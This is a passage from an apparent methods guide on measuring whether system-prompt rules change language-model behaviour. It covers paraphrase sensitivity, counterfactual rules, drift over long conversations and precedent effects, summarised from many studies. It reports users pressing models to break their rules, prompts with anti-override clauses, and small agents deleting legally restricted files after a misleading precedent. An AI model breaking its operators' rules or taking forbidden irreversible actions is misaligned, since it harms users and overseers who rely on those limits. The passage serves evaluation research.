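A paraphrase that looks equivalent can change what a rule requires. For example, the reply "Pro costs more than Basic" follows "Do not state prices" but breaks "Avoid discussing prices", so a difference in compliance between the two could come from the change in meaning. To catch such cases, the evaluator can collect a few dozen replies, including borderline ones, and ask people whether each reply follows the rule, showing each person only one wording. If the verdicts differ by wording, the paraphrase has changed the rule.

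Some of the checking can be automated. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models that judge texts give the same verdict when the judging instruction is reworded. A program checked that both instructions in a pair specified the same set of possible answers, that neither reversed the question, that both used the vocabulary of their task, and that they were not near-duplicates. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one instruction had swapped the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. They acknowledge that such checks cannot prove that two instructions call for the same judgement.

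In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check their rewordings. They gave it the code that would score the replies, so that it could compare each rewording with what the code tests. The model flagged 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which they had deliberately planted flaws, although accidental flaws may be subtler.

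### Stricter wording is not a paraphrase

Adding emphasis or detail to a rule often changes which replies satisfy it. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested system-prompt rules against users who directly asked the model to break them. They wrote each rule at three levels of strictness and ran 32 model configurations on the same 99 scenarios at each level.

| Level | What the system prompt contains | Mean compliance |
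|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule | 78.3% |
| 2 | The rule, plus clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it | 93.2% |
| 3 | Everything in level 2, plus a set refusal that the model must give | 85.0% |

The rise of 14.9 points from level 1 to level 2 shows that the added clauses helped, but not that models are sensitive to paraphrase, because level 2 contains new instructions, including restrictions on encoded text. A paraphrase test would reword level 1 without adding instructions, such as how to treat override attempts.

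The definition of success also changes from level 2 to level 3. A level 3 reply passes only if it keeps the original rule and gives the prescribed refusal, so a model that keeps the rule but refuses in its own words would fail. DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B's rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. McCauley and colleagues point out that the lower average at level 3 does not establish that models broke the original rule more often. Scoring the two requirements separately would show whether they did.

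These figures are also compliance rates, and there was no run without the rule. The missing baseline probably matters less here than in most tests, because a model without the rule would usually do what the user asked.

### What happens when only the wording changes

Zhan, Hu and colleagues tested paraphrase more closely in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026). Their benchmark, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counts the words in the whole visible reply. They tested up to thirteen models from seven providers, with three replies for each task and wording. The main results leave out two Gemini models whose saved replies were very short whatever the instruction, possibly because the software collected them incorrectly.

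Six wordings gave the following results for the other eleven models.

| Wording | Exact word count met |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

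The mean is 42.5%, the worst is 28.9% and the gap is 21.2 points. The double negative in the last row did as well as the plain request, so negative wording can't be the whole explanation. The two sentences beginning with "Avoid" differ by 18 points.

Zhan and colleagues then tried two more positive wordings on nine of the models. One was longer: "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." The other put the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N."

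| Model | Plain | Longer | Number at the end | "Avoid using any number…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 54.9% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 34.7% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 42.0% |

Moving the number to the end lowered the score by 18.2 points on average, nearly as much as the "avoid" wording did. The sentence with the number at the end is also longer than the plain one, so length may account for part of the drop. It scored 11.5 points below the other long sentence, and that difference is a better estimate of the effect of position.

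The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better with the "avoid" wording than with the plain one, but lost 45 points when the number came last. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never met the target with the "avoid" wording. A developer therefore can't use an average over other models to choose the safest wording.

Wording also changed how the models ranked. In another set of tests, the instruction "Use no word count except N" lowered compliance to 18.7%, and 24.1% of model pairs changed order relative to the plain wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth. Some of these reversals are noise, because several models had nearly equal scores. The study ran the plain wording twice on the same eleven models, and the published scores imply that 5 of the 55 pairs, or 9%, changed order between the two runs. The 24.1% is well above that rate, but the 7.4%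 reported for the study's least disruptive wording is below it.

Ambiguity does not seem to explain the differences. Five people judged whether six of the word-count instructions required exactly N words, and agreement was at least 90% for every instruction. All five accepted "Your answer should have no length other than N words" at every target length, yet models met the target 12.2 points less often with it than with the plain wording.

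The size of the gap depends on the rule. When the models could write anything from 8 to 12 words, compliance was 89.4% with a positive wording and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording (six models). When they had to use a keyword exactly once, compliance was 77.4% with the positive wording and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. In most of the additional failures, the models left the keyword out, so some may have read the instruction as a ban on the word. The human check covered only the word-count instructions, so people might also misread the keyword instruction.

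WISE has no run without the length instruction, so it measures compliance rather than the rule's effect. This doesn't affect its gaps, but its means and worst scores may include accidental compliance. One model passed a five-word task with "Jupiter is the largest planet", which it might well have written without the instruction. Compliance without the instruction could be high for the range of 8 to 12 words, because many short factual answers are about that long.

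The instructions were also in the user's message, with no system prompt, and GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off. A model that can draft an answer and count the words before replying might depend less on how the instructions are worded.

### Requiring every wording to succeed

Dong, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter score, called reliable@k. A test case passes only if the replies to all *k* versions of its prompt pass. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine prompts to each of IFEval's 541 cases. Three reword the original, three add a compatible extra instruction, and three change the constraint or the task. The researchers tested 46 models and scored the replies with programs, as in IFEval.

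| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | Original and three with extra instructions | Original and three with a changed constraint or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

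Rewording alone lowers GPT-5's score from 95.9% to 90.4%. The score falls to 78.4% with all nine added prompts, but six of those change the request itself, so the larger drop doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

Even that drop does not mean GPT-5 did worse on the reworded prompts. A case fails if any of its four replies fails, so adding prompts can lower the score but cannot raise it. GPT-5's average accuracy on the three rewordings could have been from about 90% to 98%. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently at the original rate of 4.1%, it would have passed all four versions in only 85% of cases. The actual figure is higher because failures tend to cluster on the same cases.

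A score of this kind needs a control in which the same prompt runs *k* times. Without it, we can't tell how many failures come from the new wording and how many would have occurred in another run of the old one. Greedy decoding, which this study used by default, removes random sampling but doesn't solve the problem, because a trivial edit can still change the whole reply. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though the new limit is probably no harder to interpret.

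Reliable@k is useful when a single failure is serious and customers phrase requests in many ways. For measuring a rule, the separate effects for each wording are more informative because they show whether one wording caused the failures or every wording failed occasionally.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The traditional way to score ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, is to compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model read Gemma-2's written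 answers and compared them with the correct ones.

Rankings also became steadier, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open models. However, the two methods differ in more than leniency. One uses the probabilities of the options and the other uses a written reply, so they may capture different behaviour.

Average accuracy can also stay almost the same while individual answers change, if some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In the same study, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science benchmark, that share rose to 48%.

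This objection can't explain the results for exact word counts in WISE. A lenient judge can recognise a correct answer in unexpected phrasing, but if a rule requires exactly eight words, a nine-word reply breaks it however it is phrased. Hua and colleagues' results also suggest that well-designed programs score reliably. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as those from the language-model judge (average correlations of 0.96 for both).

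The two studies also reworded different things. Hua and colleagues varied the wording of a question and the format of its options without changing the correct answer. Zhan and colleagues reworded a constraint that the model has to apply as it writes. Models may be robust to the first kind of change but sensitive to the second.

A program can still be too strict. In another part of WISE, replies had to be valid JSON, a structured data format, with no other text. Average compliance was 13.1% with the plain wording and 20.6% with an "avoid" wording, the reverse of the pattern for word counts. Nearly all failures were replies that the program couldn't parse, and both Claude models scored 0% with every wording. The reversal also depends on GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. The average for the other five models fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.7%.

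Replacing a strict program with a language-model judge brings in the judge's own sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues tried two judge models and got almost identical results, but *JudgeSense* varied the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items and ran each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a rewording. They then calculated

$$\text{cost of rewording} = \text{agreement between repeats} - \text{agreement between wordings}$$

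Rewording the judges' instructions reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, most of all when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also describes judges whose verdicts change systematically between instructions meant to be equivalent. An evaluator who needs a judge should keep the judge's instructions fixed while rewording the rule, then repeat the analysis with a second version of those instructions.

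The subtraction in *JudgeSense* would also suit a test of a rule, but it can understate the effect of rewording on a noisy judge. A judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges whose repeated verdicts agree less than 90% of the time.

### Comparing a paraphrase with a counterfactual rule

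A small gap between wordings doesn't show that a rule works, because a model that ignores the rule behaves the same under every version of it. The excluded Gemini models in WISE come close to this. Gemini 2.5 Flash met the word count 9.7% of the time with the plain wording and 9.3% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the smallest difference of any model. Its saved replies averaged about three words whether the target was 8, 10 or 12.

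A better test combines the paraphrase with a counterfactual rule, one that changes the correct answer. If the model responds to what the rule means, its outputs should differ less between two wordings of one rule than between two different rules:

$$D(\text{rule},\ \text{paraphrase}) < D(\text{rule},\ \text{counterfactual rule})$$

$D$ can be any of the distances between distributions described earlier. The table gives invented figures for the shop assistants from the earlier example, handling refund requests on day 20, and for a new third assistant that ignores the rule. Because there are only two possible answers, the total variation distance is the difference in the share of refunds granted.

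| Assistant | 30-day rule | 30-day rule, reworded | 14-day rule | Distance between wordings | Distance between rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 91% | 15% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| B | 95% | 89% | 88% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Assistant A's behaviour changes with the limit and hardly at all with the phrasing. Assistant B's changes about as much with a new phrasing as with a new limit, so its small response to the 14-day rule is weak evidence that the number itself had an effect. Assistant C's behaviour is the most stable of the three, but the rule has no effect on it.

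Sampling error inflates both distances, so the evaluator should also measure the distance between two batches of replies to the same wording. If the distance between paraphrases is no larger than this baseline, the evaluator has found no effect of wording.

If $D$ covers whole replies, the comparison can fail even for a model that applied both limits perfectly, because a change of style can affect $D$ more than the one word that states the decision. A more formal paraphrase could then produce a larger distance than the 14-day rule. Sorting the replies into "grants" and "refuses" before measuring the distance avoids this.

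In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement, though not of rules. They asked models to fill in "he" or "she" for one of two people in a sentence, such as a mechanic and a customer. They then added a preceding sentence that gave the other person's gender, which should make no difference. For each sentence, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the addition, and they used unrelated sentences as controls.

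The irrelevant pronoun substantially changed the answers in every model and was the best predictor of the model's choice, ahead of stereotypes about the person's role. This shows that the models reacted to information they should have ignored. But the added sentence never gave the gender of the person in question, so the experiment can't compare that reaction with the models' response to information they should use.

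## Whether the effect lasts through a session

A rule that changes a model's first reply may have less effect on its tenth. By then the input may contain thousands of tokens of conversation, much of it the model's own earlier replies, and the rule is a small part of the input, far back from the current turn. The earlier replies can prolong the rule's effect, as in the earlier French example, but a reply that breaks the rule can make the next breach more likely.

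Compliance can change as the conversation grows even without the rule, so a plot of compliance by turn doesn't show whether the rule's effect lasts. The comparison prompt also has to run at every turn.

### Fixed and free histories

One way to measure the effect at each turn is to hold the history fixed.

1. Record a set of conversations with the rule in place.
2. Choose a turn *t* and keep everything that the user and the model wrote before the model's reply at that turn.
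3. Generate the reply from this history twice, once with the rule and once with the comparison prompt.
4. Score the two replies as a pair, repeat for other turns, and plot the average difference against *t*.

Deleting the rule at step 3 shows how much it still affects the model's behaviour. Replacing it with a counterfactual rule, such as a 14-day refund limit instead of 30, shows whether the model still uses the rule's content. Asking the same probe question at every turn helps too, because harder requests late in the conversation could otherwise make the rule's effect seem to weaken.

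The alternative is to run the whole conversation separately under each prompt, so that each condition builds its own history. This free-history version measures the rule's total effect since the first message, including its effects through earlier replies, while the fixed-history version measures only what the rule's text adds at turn *t*.

The table gives invented compliance rates at turn 8. On the first turn, the French rule had an effect of 65 points and the referral rule 55.

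| Rule | In place throughout | Removed just before turn 8 | Never present | Fixed-history effect | Free-history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer only in French" | 95% | 90% | 30% | 5 points | 65 points |
| "Refer the customer to sales" | 25% | 10% | 5% | 15 points | 20 points |

The French rule works as well as it did at the start, although deleting it now would make little difference, because the earlier replies already carry it. The referral rule has lost most of its effect, yet its fixed-history effect is three times as large. The two measurements differ by the effect of the history that the rule left behind:

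$$\underbrace{C_{\text{throughout}} - C_{\text{never}}}_{\text{free}} = \underbrace{C_{\text{throughout}} - C_{\text{removed}}}_{\text{fixed}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{removed}} - C_{\text{never}}}_{\text{left in the history}}$$

where $C$ is the compliance rate in each column. A developer who wants to know whether the rule is worth having needs the free version. The fixed version suits someone who wants to drop the rule after a few turns to shorten the prompt. Starting from histories recorded without the rule answers a further question, which is what happens if a developer adds the rule halfway through.

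With free histories, a simulated user who reacts to each reply will take the two conversations in different directions. That is realistic, but it adds noise and makes the cause of a difference harder to trace. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) instead uses five user messages written in advance, each worded to make sense whatever the assistant has said. It also asks the last question in a fresh chat to show how the model answers it with no history. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a control that asks the same question five times in separate chats. The variation between those answers shows how much apparent drift is only sampling noise.

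An evaluator can test whether the model's own replies cause a change by editing them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using tasks that a user reveals piece by piece. They replayed the recorded user messages but replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit also shortened the history, so on a smaller set they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original. On that set, scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, which makes the shorter history an unlikely explanation for the gain.

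These experiments measured task performance, not whether the model followed rules. They also don't account for how users would have responded to the changed replies. A real user who received only "Acknowledged" would probably have complained. *IHDec* (2026) gives related evidence for system prompts. When users kept making demands that conflicted with the system prompt, replacing the model's earlier replies with ones written without those demands slowed the decline in compliance across turns.

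The labels on earlier messages can affect how much a model drifts during a conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had models play clients seeking advice, and compared their answers to probe questions before and during the conversation. All three models tested drifted less when the history marked each message as the model's own or its partner's instead of using the standard role labels. Both conditions in a rule test should therefore present the history in the same format.

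A plot by turn needs more data than a single comparison. With 200 conversations, each turn's estimate might have a margin of error of 6 points, as in the earlier worked example. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such estimates has a margin of about 8.5 points, so a fall in the effect from 20 points to 14 could easily be noise. Turns from the same conversation are not independent, so the evaluator should subtract the early effect from the late one within each conversation and calculate an interval from those differences.

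### The first measurements of instruction drift

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made the first systematic measurement of instruction drift, in which a model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds, one playing the user and the other the agent under test. The system prompts came from a set of 100 covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

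After each conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and regenerated the agent's reply. For an agent told "Always reply in French", the probe could be "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A program then scored the reply from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French.

The agent's average score across 200 conversations fell substantially within the eight rounds. The agent also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could pick up only from that copy's messages. It also drifted when the other copy had no system prompt, so that prompt wasn't the whole cause.

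The probes hold the history fixed, but the researchers didn't run the agent without its rule, so the study measures compliance by turn rather than the rule effect. For some rules, they made accidental compliance less likely by choosing probes that work against the rule. For example, an agent told to "Always respond with lots of joy" had to describe a disappointing experience.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible for the fall in compliance. When a transformer, the usual kind of language model, predicts a token, it assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. In a smaller model, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed roughly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that attention and compliance fell together.

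Their proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, to a power $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}$$

and scales down the other weights to keep the total at one. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. They compared this with inserting the system prompt again before some of the user's messages, and with classifier-free guidance. Each method can damage other abilities, so they compared the methods at strengths that caused a similar loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

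Guidance worked very well in the first round, but its effect carried over poorly to later rounds. Split-softmax did better than repeating the prompt early in the conversation but worse late in it. Across the range of strengths, split-softmax kept compliance at least as high as either alternative for the same loss of accuracy. The comparison used only five system prompts and one model from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

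Guidance may have worked poorly in later rounds because the log-ratio shrank as the conversation grew, leaving less to amplify. Li and colleagues did not report log-ratios by turn, so this explanation is untested. Whatever the cause, a sweep of guidance strength on first replies is weak evidence of how guidance will affect later ones.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) questioned whether drift keeps growing. At each turn they calculated the KL divergence between a test model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, given the same history and goal. The divergence levelled off within the eight to ten turns they studied. Reminding LLaMA-3.1-8B of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered its estimated long-run divergence from 20.4 to 17.6.

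Most of that divergence may come from ordinary differences between two unrelated models, so it could stay level even if the instruction stopped having an effect. Dongre and colleagues also found that high values tended to fall at the next turn. Independent random variation around a constant average would produce the same pattern without the restoring force that they inferred from it.

### Reminders during the conversation

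*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested several ways of countering drift in recent models. In 28-turn conversations, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every fourth turn, four models rated the symptoms visible in the latest segment on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 54.

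There were 1,200 conversations, 200 in each of six conditions. Every conversation included the system prompt describing the student. In the "fixed" conditions, the software inserted a message after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In the "triggered" conditions, it inserted a message from the second rating onwards whenever the score differed from the first by more than about 4.3 points. Each message affected only the student's next reply and then disappeared from the history.

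| Inserted message | Timing | Average final score | Decline per rating after the second | Reduction in that decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona description | Triggered | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Triggered | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
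| Instruction about specific behaviours | Triggered | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Average scores started between 26.2 and 27.5, and the student's symptoms faded under every condition. Waiting for a trigger had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which only asked the model to remember its persona.

In the last condition, a separate model compared the current ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences of instructions telling the student what to show more or less of. The 87% covers only the decline after the second rating, when the first instructions could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with these instructions and 19.9 points without any, so the decline was 61% smaller.

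That result does not show that the original persona prompt lasted longer. The model received a new, more specific rule each time, based on the same questionnaire later used to score the model. Leins and colleagues point out that the instructions may have improved the score more than they improved the portrayal. The design also can't separate the benefit of specific content from the benefit of the extra information given to the monitoring model.

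The control condition omits the reminders but keeps the persona prompt, so the experiment has no baseline without a persona. A final score of 7.6 might be close to what the same models would score without one, which would mean the prompt had almost stopped working, or it might be well above that. The topic could also explain some of the decline, since a student who has already described losing homework may have fewer mishaps left to report. Running the same conversation without the persona would help settle both points.

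### How one correct decision can weaken a later one

Drift is usually gradual, but a single earlier event can change whether a model follows a rule. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small models that decide whether to carry out irreversible requests, such as deleting a file. The model received ten requests in a row and could carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

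The seventh item was restricted, for example a file under an active legal hold. The two versions of the queue differed only in the third item. It was an ordinary file in one version and a look-alike in the other, a file with a similar hold that the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct. A model that judged each item on its own status would treat the seventh item the same way in both versions.

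The safe rate, the share of runs in which the model left the restricted item alone, was lower after a look-alike in all 13 open-weight models tested. It fell from 94.5% to 47.1% in Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, and by 0.3 percentage points in the least affected. Each model's figures come from the sampling setting that produced its largest effect. At a single setting used for all 13 models, two had no violations with either queue.

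The user's side of the history was fixed in advance, but the model chose its own actions. To test whether those actions affected the later decision on the restricted item, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the model had released the look-alike, changed only that recorded action to "skip" or "ask", and had the model make the later decision again. In all seven models of the main swap test, the later decision moved towards the inserted action. Changing the action at an ordinary item to "skip" had only about a fifth of the effect, so the models were mostly copying what they had done with a similar item.

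The distance between the look-alike and the restricted item made little consistent difference. Nemotron-3.5 broke the restriction in 54% of runs when the look-alike came immediately before the restricted item and 59% when it came eight places earlier, compared with 6% when there was no look-alike. Such an effect would not necessarily wear off with more conversation in between.

Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the look-alike's effect in every model tested. It also removed more of the effect than restating the rule did in the models where the study compared the two. In a test of one model's token probabilities, the look-alike made the forbidden action more probable. Restating the rule removed 16% of that increase, with a confidence interval that included zero, while stating the status removed all of it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the status field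 gives the model the answer and a reminder doesn't, but the result suggests that the models' main difficulty was applying the rule to the current item.

The prompt never states the rule in the main tasks, which involve deleting files, approving refunds and removing software packages. The model has to infer it from details such as a legal-hold tag. The study's "restatement" of the rule may therefore be the first explicit statement the model receives, and the 13-model result is not direct evidence about rules in a system prompt.

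Two further tests do put the rule in the model's context. In a telecoms task, the rule is not to lift a line's suspension after the contract has ended. In a data-sharing task, the rule covers what the model may disclose. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke the rule, first after an ordinary item and then after a look-alike.

| Model | Main tasks, rule not stated | Telecoms, rule stated | Data sharing, rule stated |
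|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 5.5%, 52.9% | 4.7%, 61.7% | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5%, 47.9% | 2.6%, 19.8% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0%, 30.2% | 0.3%, 5.2% | 52.6%, 79.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5%, 23.4% | 0.3%, 2.5% | 43.2%, 56.8% |

An explicit rule did not prevent the problem. The increase was much smaller for the Qwen models in the telecoms task than in the main tasks, but the models also reasoned before acting in that task, so the explicit rule may not be the reason. The data-sharing results cover only models in which the look-alike raised disclosure, so they don't measure how common the problem is.

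None of these tests includes a run without the rule. If Nemotron-3.5 would have lifted the suspension every time without the rule, the rule effect in the telecoms task was 95 points after an ordinary request and 38 after a look-alike. An evaluator could measure the effect directly by running both histories with and without the rule. For the shop assistant, one history might include a late refund that a manager had approved, followed by a late request with no approval. Long histories of unrelated questions would test whether the assistant still follows the refund rule many turns later, but they would miss failures that follow a look-alike request.
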